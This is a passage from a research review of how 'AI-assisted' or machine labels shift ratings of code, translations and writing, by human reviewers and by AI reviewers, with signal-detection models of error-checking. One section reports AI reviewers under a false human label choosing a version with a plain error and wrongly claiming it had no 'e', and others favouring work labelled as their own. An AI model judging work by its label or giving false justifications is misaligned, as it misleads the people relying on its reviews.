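However, some evaluators penalise AI use even when they know how well the person performed. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored profiles that differed in accuracy and in how often the person had followed an AI's recommendations. Accuracy mattered most, but following three more recommendations lowered a person's score by 1.08 points, more than a wrong answer did. A profile that was 10 percentage points less accurate could still rank higher if it showed less reliance on AI. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores individually showed a significant effect of AI reliance, 69 gave lower scores for it. The evaluators in the experiment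 had already been judged for their own use of AI.

An employer might reasonably prefer the more independent worker, for example if the AI won't always be available. But the accuracy figure is enough for someone who only has to decide whether the answers are right.

The size of the penalty also depends on what people think the AI did. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, a physician's competence rating averaged 5.99 without AI, 4.94 when the physician used AI to verify a decision, and 3.71 when AI was the primary tool. Medicine differs from programming, but a label such as "AI-assisted" could describe either kind of use, so two reviewers who read it may picture very different amounts of human work.

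### Women, and reviewers who don't use AI

Gai and colleagues' participants rated women below men overall, and the drop for using AI was 0.83 points for women against 0.41 for men. If the groups were equal in size, the published averages imply roughly these competence ratings:

| Stated author | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Woman | 6.6 | 5.8 |

A woman who worked alone was rated about the same as a man who had used AI. Participants estimated that women had contributed less to the work, but the gender gap in ratings remained when the researchers controlled for this.

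It is less certain that AI use harms women's ratings more than men's. On the same assumption of equal groups, the p-value is about 0.09 for the difference between the two drops and about 0.02 for the men's drop alone. These figures suggest that men were penalized too, though probably less than women. Gai, however, said in an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that a man who uses AI "doesn't get penalized for that".

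The reviewer's own use of AI made a larger difference. Reviewers who hadn't adopted the tool rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while adopters' ratings didn't change significantly (p = 0.826). Butler and colleagues give the two effects as −0.46 and −0.02 standard deviations. Men who hadn't adopted the tool were harshest on women who had, rating them 1.79 points lower. That is the most extreme result among eight combinations of the reviewer's gender, the reviewer's AI use and the author's gender, so it likely overstates the true effect.

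About two-thirds of the reviewers must have been non-adopters for the two groups' drops to average 0.62. If only one-third had been, the average drop would have been about 0.33. The overall figure of 9% therefore reflects the mix of reviewers at one company. At a company with a different mix, the drop could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.90 points, even if adopters and non-adopters each responded to the label in the same way.

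Wider adoption of AI would shrink the penalty only if using AI changes how people judge others who use it. Nobody assigned these engineers to use or avoid the tool, so those who adopted it may already have thought well of it. Engineers who adopt it later because their managers insist may keep their low opinion of colleagues who rely on it.

In a separate survey, Gai and colleagues asked 919 engineers whether a manager would think less of their ability if the manager knew they used AI for coding. Few expected this, and average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 1.96 among women and 1.75 among men. Still, 61% of those who expected a minimal penalty used the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. If people who fear being judged avoid AI or hide it, the openly AI-assisted work in a company's records will come mostly from its more confident engineers. This is another reason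 such records can't replace an experiment with assigned labels.

### How strong is the null result at Microsoft?

Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty would appear among people who use AI routinely. In their study, 447 engineers completed 1,788 reviews. The code was attributed to four fictional authors with gender-neutral names and pictures, two of them Level 1 Engineers and two of them much more senior Principal Engineers. At each level, one author had used AI and the other hadn't. The researchers paired authors with code at random, so any difference in code quality between the labels was due to chance.

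After each review, the engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security. They also rated the author's coding ability and said how strongly they agreed that the author was competent, skilful and masterful. The researchers put these ratings on a common scale, roughly in standard deviations, and combined them into one score for the code and another for the author.

The AI label had no detectable effect on the author's competence score (−0.034, 95% interval −0.130 to 0.061, p = 0.48) or on the code's score. The estimate for the code was +0.019 (p = 0.73) after excluding the one piece that really was AI-generated. But a senior title raised the author's competence score by 0.178 (p < 0.001) and the code's score by 0.148 (p = 0.001). Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a Principal Engineer had written it.

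This null result is much more precise than the one from the Bologna translation students. Gai and colleagues found a penalty equivalent to about −0.28 on the scale used here. The interval excludes a penalty half that size, but not one a third that size.

All of this assumes that the engineers noticed the label. It was a plain sentence at the end of the description of the change, and the researchers never asked participants whether they had seen it. Reviews in which engineers missed it would have diluted any effect. With a true penalty of −0.28 in reviews where they noticed it, the average effect would be about −0.20 if they noticed it in 70% of reviews, which is well outside the interval, but about −0.11 if they noticed it in 40%, which is inside. The experiment rules out a penalty as large as Gai and colleagues' only if engineers noticed the label in at least about half of the reviews.

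The main evidence on whether engineers noticed the label is indirect and comes from an optional feedback box at the end of each review. Among the reviews where engineers wrote something in the box, 28 of 238 with the AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 with the label saying that no AI was used (p < 0.001), so some engineers had clearly noticed. The 28 are only 12% of the responses with the AI label, but most people who notice a routine statement wouldn't comment on it, so the share who noticed is probably much higher, though it's unknown by how much.

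The first question after each review asked for the author's level, and only 48.1% of the answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think many participants gave their own judgment of the author's level instead, partly because someone in a pilot test had read the question that way. Consistent with this, the engineers' ratings of the code's quality correlated much more strongly with these answers (0.41) than with the real title (0.09). But some engineers may not have noticed the title, although it stayed in a header next to the author's name and photo. If they could miss the title, they could also have missed a sentence in the description.

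The comparison between the two labels wasn't quite fair, either. The title was more prominent than the AI sentence, and the question about the author's level reminded engineers of rank just before they gave their ratings. No question reminded them of AI, although the one about level referred them to the "commit message", which contained the AI sentence, so it may have led some of them to read it. The titles were also far apart in seniority, whereas the AI label described only assistance. These figures therefore don't show that rank generally biases reviewers more than AI does.

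One of Butler and colleagues' two explanations for the missing penalty is that their participants were used to AI. Besides using it to write code, 81.2% used it in code reviews. Participants rated their comfort with others knowing they generated code with AI at 6.17 out of 7. This explanation fits Gai and colleagues' finding of no penalty among adopters.

The other explanation is that the label presented AI as an assistant to a human author, whereas in Huang and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment the machine was the author. That may help explain why the results differ from Huang's, but it can't explain why they differ from Gai's, because Gai and colleagues also described a human author with AI assistance and found a penalty.

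The author's job title changed the engineers' opinions of both the code and its author, but not how many comments they left. Researchers who had collected only ratings might have assumed that the engineers were checking junior colleagues' code more critically, which they weren't, judging by the number of comments. Gai and colleagues' experiment measured only opinions, so the AI penalty it found may not extend to checking.

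### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Outside software, the evidence for a penalty is broader. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, University of Arizona, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had graded with AI. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

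Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a person had checked its output. Trust still fell, and it fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use.

They attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy, meaning people's sense that a way of working is proper. People expect human effort in writing, judging and creating, and they learn from a disclosure that someone departed from this norm. This differs from the explanation based on skill, because a student may think that a professor is able to grade essays and still feel that handing the job to a machine is wrong.

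According to Butler and colleagues, Schilke and Reimann project in their journal paper that the penalty will persist as AI spreads, because it was weaker but still present among people with a favourable view of technology. Schilke and Reimann are more cautious in the University of Arizona article for general readers, where they say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade and suggest that a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted could soften it.

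Schilke and Reimann's findings differ most from the engineers' results on the effect of personal experience. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, a business-school article on the same experiments, they report that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the penalty. Gai and colleagues found the penalty only among non-adopters.

These findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of experience. Gai and colleagues' adopters used the same tool for the same job as the person they were judging, at a company that had encouraged everyone to use it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for email may not accept that professors should grade with one. If the penalty reflects legitimacy, it should depend on what people consider normal for the particular task, and general experience with AI may do little to change that.

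The outcomes also differ. Trust covers honesty and goodwill as well as skill, so people can lose trust in someone without thinking them incompetent. The engineers also had the code to judge. A client who hears that a designer uses AI may have less evidence, so the disclosure could influence them more.

Widespread use of AI may not be enough to remove the penalty. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, a study by the workplace software company Atlassian, reports that 94% of US knowledge workers use AI at work. Yet in an experiment with nearly 1,000 of them, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. They also rated the colleague as "10x lazier".

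At Microsoft, the AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of laziness or on whether engineers would recommend hiring the author. Almost everyone in both groups used AI, so something else must explain the difference between them. It could be the norms of programming, the prominence of the disclosure, or that engineers were reviewing actual code. An experiment could test the effect of prominence fairly easily by showing Microsoft's engineers the same sentence in the header, beside the author's title.

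### Ratings of a labelled translation

Translation researchers have studied this much less, and the label means something different in their field. "AI-assisted" code still has a human author who submits it and is responsible for it, but a translation labelled as machine-made has no human translator, so a low rating can only apply to the text or the system.

Asscher and Glikson (2021) ran the clearest experiment, reported in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*. They showed 284 people online a translation produced for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful, and attributed the same wording to either a machine or a person. Participants rated the supposed machine translation as less accurate and reliable, less able to convey the speaker's cultural and emotional difference, and less likely to help the immigrant. Both professional translators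 and non-translators showed this bias.

The abstract reports the direction of these differences but not their sizes. If half of the participants saw each label, a difference would have to be about 0.23 standard deviations to be significant in a simple comparison, so the effects were probably at least that large and could have been much larger.

This result conflicts with Gai and colleagues' finding that the label barely affected ratings of the code, possibly because the translations were harder to rate from the text alone. A programmer can trace what a function does, but nobody can confirm from the wording of a translation that it will help an immigrant in a tense conversation. When the work gives little evidence on a question, people have more reason to rely on what they already believe about machines. This can't be the full explanation, because translators can check accuracy against the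 original, and they too gave lower ratings to translations labelled as machine-generated.

The scenario was also chosen to raise ethical concerns. People may object to leaving a vulnerable person dependent on a machine, which could lower all their ratings. They might show less bias when rating a translated instruction manual or, like the students at Bologna, a course description. The experiment predates the wide use of language models for translation, and opinions of machine translation may have improved since.

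Few other experiments have readers rate the same translation under both labels, so most of the remaining evidence can't separate the effect of the label from that of the text or of readers' guesses about its source. The university instructors in Alkhofi's study and the readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study of novels, for example, guessed the source themselves. The novel readers saw no labels, yet human translations had about four times the odds of a higher rating for acceptability as a published translation (p = 0.007), and a similar advantage for smoothness. Readers who find a labelled machine translation clumsy may therefore be judging the text correctly.

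Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022) found that people rated both emails and their senders less positively when the emails were machine-translated than when non-native speakers had written them in English. The wording differed between the two sets, which limits what the comparison shows about labelling. People misread the sender's social intentions more often in the machine-translated emails, so they may have rated the senders lower because the translations sounded less friendly or polite than the senders intended.

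A machine label might help the author when the writing is clumsy. Gao, Xu and colleagues point out in *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations* that clumsy English can come from a colleague's limited fluency or from errors in machine translation. A reader who knows that a machine translated the message can blame the machine. The label could therefore reduce both the credit someone gets for good work and the blame they get for bad work. Programmers are probably less protected from blame, because reviewers expect them to have checked the code before submitting it.

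Asscher and Glikson also found that participants who rated the machine translation lower had a stronger wish to intervene by changing the original message. The researchers assigned the labels but not the opinions, so something else, such as sympathy for the immigrant, may have led some participants both to rate the translation lower and to want to intervene. Changing a message to help someone is also different from correcting a translation error, and people may not make the changes they wish to make. When the trainees at Bologna had to edit, the machine label had no significant effect on how much they changed.

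## Do AI reviewers respond to the label?

AI reviewers often rate the same work differently when its stated author changes. The effect is usually small in current models, and its direction can vary with the model and the work. There is much less evidence that a label changes how many errors AI reviewers catch.

Language models now check a good deal of what other models write. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI coding agents on GitHub. At least 248,641 of them (8.8%) received an AI review, usually from the same product that wrote the code. The author's identity is often visible to the reviewing model because some agents sign their work. Claude Code, for example, adds a line naming Claude as co-author. In translation, *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that a Gemini model's ratings agreed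 with native speakers' ratings at least as well as human annotators typically agree with each other.

With AI reviewers, as with human ones, it is hard to tell from review records whether they responded to the label or to the code. The AI reviewer CodeRabbit suggested restructuring more often in Claude Code's pull requests than in Copilot's (35.0% against 10.5%), but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that the code itself may explain the difference.

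### Choosing between two versions of a story

The widely cited finding that models favour human authors comes from Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*. They took 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models compared the two versions and chose the one that matched the style better. The versions had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The table shows how often the evaluators chose GPT-4's version.

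| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by 14 models, and the difference was 25.8 points. The effect was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't explain it.

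These figures probably overstate a label's effect on an ordinary review, where the reviewer checks a single translation or code change instead of choosing between two texts. When there are two texts, swapping the labels helps one and harms the other at the same time, and even a slight preference can decide the choice if they seem about equally good. The models are also dated. Haverals and Martin ran the experiment in 2025, and the largest effect came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old.

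One of the 30 styles required avoiding the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times, while the human version never did. Models chose the faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. Some justified the choice by stating that the text contained no "e". People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the correct one (12 of 31), though that difference could be chance. The false human label seems to have made models more likely to overlook or excuse a plain error, at least in this one text.

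### One document under several names

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested newer models on one document at a time. Three models scored the writing in four documents by Popov on a scale from 0 to 10. The filename named either no author, a person (Sergey or Chen), or an AI model. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in total.

Popov's main comparison sets the AI names against the average of "Sergey" and no name. The other published comparisons make it possible to separate the two:

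| Reviewer | AI name compared with no name | AI name compared with "Sergey" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | −0.25 |

Sonnet scored documents with an AI name higher than documents with no name, but it scored documents with the name "Sergey" just as high. An experiment that compared only a machine label with no label would have made Sonnet look biased towards machines. Experiments on people that use an unlabelled comparison group, such as Tang and colleagues' study of code repair, could mislead in the same way.

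The effect also depended on the document. In Popov's main comparison, AI names lowered Sonnet's score for a teaching assignment by 0.15 points and raised its score for a book extract by 0.23. Popov then had the models score 90 AI-written texts, and all three gave lower scores under AI names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. But only about 18% of the label-related variation in Sonnet's scores was consistent from text to text, compared with about 63% for the other two models.

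What the label says the AI did matters as well. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers wrote or scored 23,652 reviews. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference to the ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, Gemini 4 Argon's rating fell by 0.48 points on a 10-point scale and Sonnet 5.5's by 0.19, while three of the other reviewers showed no significant change. (These figures are for ratings without a written review.)

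Every reviewer gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. That fits one of Butler and colleagues' explanations for the lack of a penalty at Microsoft, where the label described AI only as an assistant. The comparison isn't perfect, because the AI-author statement was also the only statement of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper.

Gemini 3.8 Flash took 4.12 points off papers labelled as AI-authored when it gave a rating straight away, but only 0.51 when it wrote a review first. Perhaps a reviewer that has to discuss the work relies less on the label. But Leysen and colleagues didn't know which papers were sound, so they couldn't tell whether writing a review first led to better judgements.

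Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, varied the true source and the stated source independently, as Daems and Macken did with translations. Ten models scored sets of story ingredients that either they or another model had selected from a fixed list. On a 7-point scale, the sets averaged about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had selected them. The true source had little chance to affect the scores, because the researchers had matched the sets on scores that the same model gave them without labels.

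### Code with and without a planted bug

An experiment from September 2026 tested whether models hold opinions about other models and act on them when reviewing code. Its author used a model to generate 100 pieces of Python code, each 26 to 45 lines long. Each piece had a sound version and a version that differed only by a planted bug, with 33 types of bug across the set. The reported results cover 63 of the pieces, after the author checked ten by hand and an AI agent checked the rest.

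The reviewers were three models whose weights anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They had to choose between merging the code immediately and testing it first. The prompt either included a line attributing the code to a named model, an invented model or "an external assistant", or left that line out. In the main condition, testing took three minutes and merging a bug meant losing two hours.

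Without a label, Qwen gave testing an average probability of 91% for faulty code and 84% for sound code. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, these probabilities give a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.35. This many false alarms is reasonable, because at those costs testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bug is above 2.5%. When the instructions were in Chinese, the probabilities fell to 66% and 49%, and sensitivity was about 0.44. The language of the instructions therefore changed Qwen's threshold for testing much more than its ability to recognise bugs.

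The stated author also affected the reviewers' decisions. With English instructions, attributing the code to Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's average probability of merging from about 12% to 31%. An invented name raised it by 8 points, so part of the effect came from naming any author. Qwen was more cautious with code attributed to its own model family than with code attributed to other well-known models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, was most lenient towards OpenAI names, although any name made it test more. Labels naming Gemma models switched 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. The three reviewers did not agree on a ranking of the other models.

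The published label effects are averages over sound and faulty code, so they don't show how many of those 34 switches would have caught a bug and how many would have been false alarms. None of the labels named a person, so the experiment compares responses to different machine authors and can't show whether models treat machines differently from people. The author also cautions that the reviewers had their reasoning mode turned off, that all the code came from one generator, and that the reviewers' training data predated the newest models.

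Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed models two pieces of code, one better than the other, and added a note favouring one of them. The 12 kinds of note they tested included a famous model's name and a statement that the reviewing model's own family had written the code. Several kinds made the models more likely to choose the favoured code whether or not it was better, which raised accuracy when it was and lowered accuracy, often substantially, when it wasn't.

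Current models may have little room to catch more faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A label that made such reviewers more suspicious could hardly help them catch more faulty designs, but it could easily lead them to reject more correct ones.

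### Do models catch different errors?

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that labelling an answer as a model's own slightly raised the model's rating of it but had almost no effect on whether the model corrected it. They gave models a proposed answer to a question and attributed it to the model itself or to another assistant. Averaged over 40 model versions, the "own" label raised the rating by 0.1 points on a 7-point scale. In the matching correction task, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the task was too easy to reveal a difference. On another set of questions that left more room for error, the rate of correct final answers across 18 versions differed by only 0.11 percentage points between the labels (95% interval −1.25 to 1.45).

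Reviewers that miss most errors could behave differently. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and gave them to two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large. The papers listed no authors, authors at prestigious universities, or authors at invented minor institutions. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and the authors' affiliations had no significant effect. Telling the models to cross-check each paper's numbers, figures and references raised the detection rate to 22.2%. The study tested the effect of prestige rather than machine authorship, but the instructions mattered far more than the stated author.

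Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison between AI reviewers and people in *Label Over Logic?*. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw one of five labels throughout. Three models rated the same comments under the same labels.

| Label | People's average rating of flawed comments (1–5) |
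|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None | 2.40 |

People gave sound comments similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84 overall. The human label therefore made them worse at telling flawed comments from sound ones, and didn't only shift their threshold. People who saw either of the two mainly human labels also spent about 11% less time on the task. On this evidence, the AI label didn't improve people's judgement compared with no label.

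The label didn't significantly affect how well Nahar and colleagues' models separated flawed comments from sound ones. That seems to contradict Haverals and Martin, whose models responded to labels more than people did. The difference in tasks could explain this, since reviewers can find a fallacy in the text, but choosing the better of two literary imitations is largely a matter of taste. Nahar and colleagues also used newer models and had them rate one comment at a time.

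### How a larger human study could work

AI reviewers are cheap to test at scale. Popov's 10,944 scores cost about $36 and were precise enough to detect average differences of well under 0.1 points. A model can also score the same document again with no memory of the first time, while a person who has already found an error will remember it. In a human study, each reviewer should therefore see a given piece of work only once, and each piece should appear equally often under each label.

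Suppose each reviewer checks 40 short pieces, half of them faulty, and sees each label on half of the faulty pieces and half of the sound ones. If reviewers catch about half of the faults and the label affects them all similarly, a study would need around 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the share of faults they catch. It would need almost 3,200 people if each made only one decision.

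The study would also need many pieces of work. If the label's effect varies from piece to piece with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with four faulty pieces has a standard error of 5 points from this source alone, however many people take part. With 100 faulty pieces spread across the reviewers, that standard error falls to 1 point. Most of the experiments on translators and programmers used only a few texts or programs, so their results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

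Researchers should also check that reviewers noticed the label, which Butler and colleagues didn't do. In the September 2026 code experiment, the models correctly named the stated author 99.8% of the time when asked afterwards.

The size and direction of the effects are much less likely to carry over to people. Models learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes to machine authors, as Haverals and Martin suggest. But in both experiments that compared people and models directly, they responded differently to the same labels on the same texts. A model also isn't paid at a rate that depends on what the job is called, and it has no colleague to offend. And collecting 152 scores from one model is more like asking one reviewer 152 times than asking 152 reviewers.

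## What could explain the mixed results?

A machine label could change how people check work in at least five ways. Reviewers may expect more errors, or they may trust the machine and check less. They may look for different kinds of error, or feel more responsible for catching them. In translation, the job name that comes with the label may suggest a lighter edit. The table shows the effect each would have on its own.

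| Effect of the machine label | Time | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer expects more errors | Longer | More | More |
| Reviewer defers to a reliable machine | Shorter | Fewer | Fewer |
| Reviewer looks for different errors | Moves to other parts of the work | More of the expected kinds, fewer of the rest | More of the expected kinds, fewer of the rest |
| Reviewer feels more responsible | Longer | More | More |
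| Reviewer thinks the job is a lighter edit | Shorter | Fewer | Fewer |

If the label made reviewers feel less responsible, the predictions in that row would reverse. Several of these effects could also occur together and cancel each other out.

### How expecting more errors changes decisions

Suppose a reviewer considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad. Each passage gives the reviewer some evidence, such as an odd phrase. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence would be in a faulty passage than in a sound one. To make the fewest mistakes, the reviewer should flag a passage when the ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of passages they expect to be faulty. The ratio must exceed 19 (95/5) if they expect errors in 5% of passages, but only 4 (80/20) if they expect errors in 20%.

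We can turn this into hits and false alarms by assuming that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for sound passages and another of the same width for faulty ones, centred 1.5 standard deviations higher. That distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′. The reviewer flags a passage when its evidence is more than d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ standard deviations above the average for sound passages.

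| Expected error rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Flagging point | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.67 | 43% | 4.7% |

The more suspicious reviewer catches almost four times as many errors, despite being no better at telling errors from sound work. Whether this is an improvement depends on the true error rate. If 50 of 1,000 passages are faulty, this reviewer catches about 22 errors instead of 6, but flags 45 sound passages instead of 3. Total mistakes (missed errors plus false alarms) rise from about 48 to 73. If 200 are faulty, total mistakes fall from about 180 to 151.

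A sense of responsibility can have the same effect. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the reviewer should divide the required ratio by how many times worse it is. A reviewer who expects errors in 5% of passages but considers a miss 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm will also act at a ratio of 4. This reviewer's hits and false alarms will match those of someone who expects errors in 20% of passages and weighs both mistakes equally. Researchers therefore can't distinguish suspicion from responsibility by counting hits and false alarms alone.

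Expecting more errors should also make people search for longer. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, calculates when a searcher should give up. If the chance that there is a target is initially c, and the searcher has checked a share s of the possible places without finding it, the remaining chance is (1 − s)c/(1 − sc). Suppose a reviewer stops once the remaining chance of an error falls to 5%. A reviewer who initially puts the chance at 10% has to check about 53% of the work, and one who puts it at 20% has to check about 79%, which takes 50% longer at a steady pace.

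### Evidence from X-rays and search tasks

Radiologists look longer when they expect more disease. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice. Half of the images were abnormal, but the researchers gave different figures before each reading. When the figure was higher, the radiologists made more fixations and spent longer on each image, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers measured accuracy with ROC analysis, which assesses how well readers separate abnormal from normal images across all thresholds for calling an image abnormal, so a change in threshold alone wouldn't affect it.

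Fanshawe applied the search model to this study and a similar one by the same group. The radiologists spent about 8 to 10 seconds on normal images when they were told that 30% of the set was abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they were told 73%. By the model's estimate, they checked about half of each image in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. But the model assumes that radiologists always stop searching when the remaining chance of disease falls to the same level, so these estimates don't test whether they do.

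The extra suspicion can increase false alarms. For *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016) had 33 radiologists read 47 chest images, ten of which contained a nodule. The radiologists correctly cleared significantly fewer healthy images when the notes mentioned previous cancer than when the notes described a visa applicant (p = 0.02). They didn't find significantly more nodules, but with only ten to find, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. In a related experiment with 17 radiologists, *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists* (Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) found that radiologists searched longer when the clinical information suggested disease.

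Even one sentence of instructions can make a difference. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, asked students to find T shapes among about 24 similar shapes, with 15 seconds per display. Every display contained one or two Ts. They correctly told 45 students to expect "1 or 2 targets", but told another 39 that there would be "0, 1, or 2". The table shows the results for displays with a single faint T.

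| Measure | Told 0, 1 or 2 | Told 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| False alarms | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Search time when they missed the target (seconds) | 9.4 | 13.7 |

The difference lasted through all 297 displays. The students got no feedback on accuracy after a short practice, so those who gave up early never learned that they had missed something. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. (They tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

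The students seem to have changed two thresholds. They searched longer before quitting, which gave them more chances to see a target, and they probably also needed less evidence before clicking on a shape. The calculation above covers only the second change, because it assumes the reviewer examines every passage. A label that makes people read parts they would have skipped could raise hits much more than false alarms.

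The largest body of evidence concerns targets that really are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in about half of the displays with one in which they appeared in at most 30%. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the contrast between the two measures is clear.

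Those studies are an imperfect guide to labels for two reasons. First, the shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, but translators and programmers often never hear about the errors they missed. Second, people in those studies could learn the frequency from experience. A label doesn't show how often errors occur, so reviewers have to estimate it from what they already believe about machines.

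Experience may also outweigh what people are told. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) trained 48 students to remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building, with an average of either two or six per trial. They then told the students accurately whether the number would change. Students who had trained with six and then searched for two still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that, in two earlier experiments, cues about the likelihood of a target had little effect because people relied on their overall experience.

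### Longer looking at labelled code

Khojah and colleagues found a 39% increase in fixation time, which would be expected if the label made programmers anticipate more faults. In Fanshawe's model, a reviewer who stops checking when the chance of error falls to 5% would show an increase that large if the chance they expected at the start rose from 10% to only about 16%. Reed and colleagues' radiologists also looked longer, with no measurable change in accuracy, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure accuracy.

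The comparison with X-rays is imperfect, because a radiologist who searches for longer may reach parts of the image they would otherwise have skipped. The labelled regions of code were 2 to 25 lines long, so most programmers probably read every line with or without the label. They must then have spent much of the extra time rereading or thinking, which helps only if they eventually recognise the fault.

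Fanshawe extends the model to searchers who can look straight at a target without recognising it. Suppose a programmer expects a 20% chance of a fault, recognises half of the faults they read, and never raises a false alarm. After reading all the code once and finding nothing, they should still put the chance of a fault at 11%. They have good reason to read it again, but if they missed the fault because they don't know how a function behaves, a second reading may not help.

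Participants' explanations also suggest that they expected errors more often in labelled code. Some said that language models make more mistakes as the amount of code grows, which could explain why the label added the most time on longer and more complex regions. If programmers expected errors equally often in all labelled code, the model would predict roughly the same percentage increase in time everywhere.

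Reading labelled code didn't detectably change how long participants spent on later unlabelled code. If the label had made them more suspicious in general, some of that suspicion would probably have carried over. Any added suspicion seems to have applied mainly to the labelled code, although the estimates may be too imprecise to rule out a small carryover.

Beliefs about responsibility and different expectations about errors remain possible explanations. Participants disagreed about whether the original developer or the reviewer was responsible for verifying generated code. A reviewer who suspects that the developer hasn't checked the code has reason to look longer, even if they think the tool makes few errors. The prompt and highlighting could also have added time without changing any of these beliefs.

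### How the explanations fit the experiments

The idea that people expect more errors in machine-generated work fits Tang and colleagues' results, in which programmers who knew the code was machine-generated searched more and made better repairs. But every scored piece of code was faulty, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. The idea also fits Huang and colleagues' scanner experiment, where participants accepted slightly fewer machine-labelled patches, if that difference was real. It fits less well with Bertram and colleagues' ten students, who spent no longer on machine-labelled patches and accepted slightly more of them. Daems and Macken's results contradict it most directly, because their translators made fewer changes to machine translation when they knew a machine had produced it.

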